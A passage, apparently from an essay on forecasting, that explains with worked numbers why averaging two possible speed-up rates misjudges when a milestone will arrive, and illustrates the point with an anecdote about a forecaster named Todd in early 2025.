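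The changes for the third row are smaller. If a milestone was six years away on the old trend, a speed-up of 1.4 brings it to 4.3 years and one of 1.9 to 3.2 years. For work that depends on judgement, the forecaster may see only a 50% chance that the 1.9 speed-up applies. The chance of meeting a four-year deadline is then also about 50%, because the milestone arrives in about 3.2 years with the speed-up and six without it. Averaging the rates of 1 and 1.9 instead gives a date a little over four years away, which would wrongly suggest that the milestone will probably miss the deadline.

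Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often forecast a result halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Progress then followed the fast trend. Two separate forecasts with a probability on each would have shown how early the milestones could come, and he would have known which one to drop after the first few months of results.
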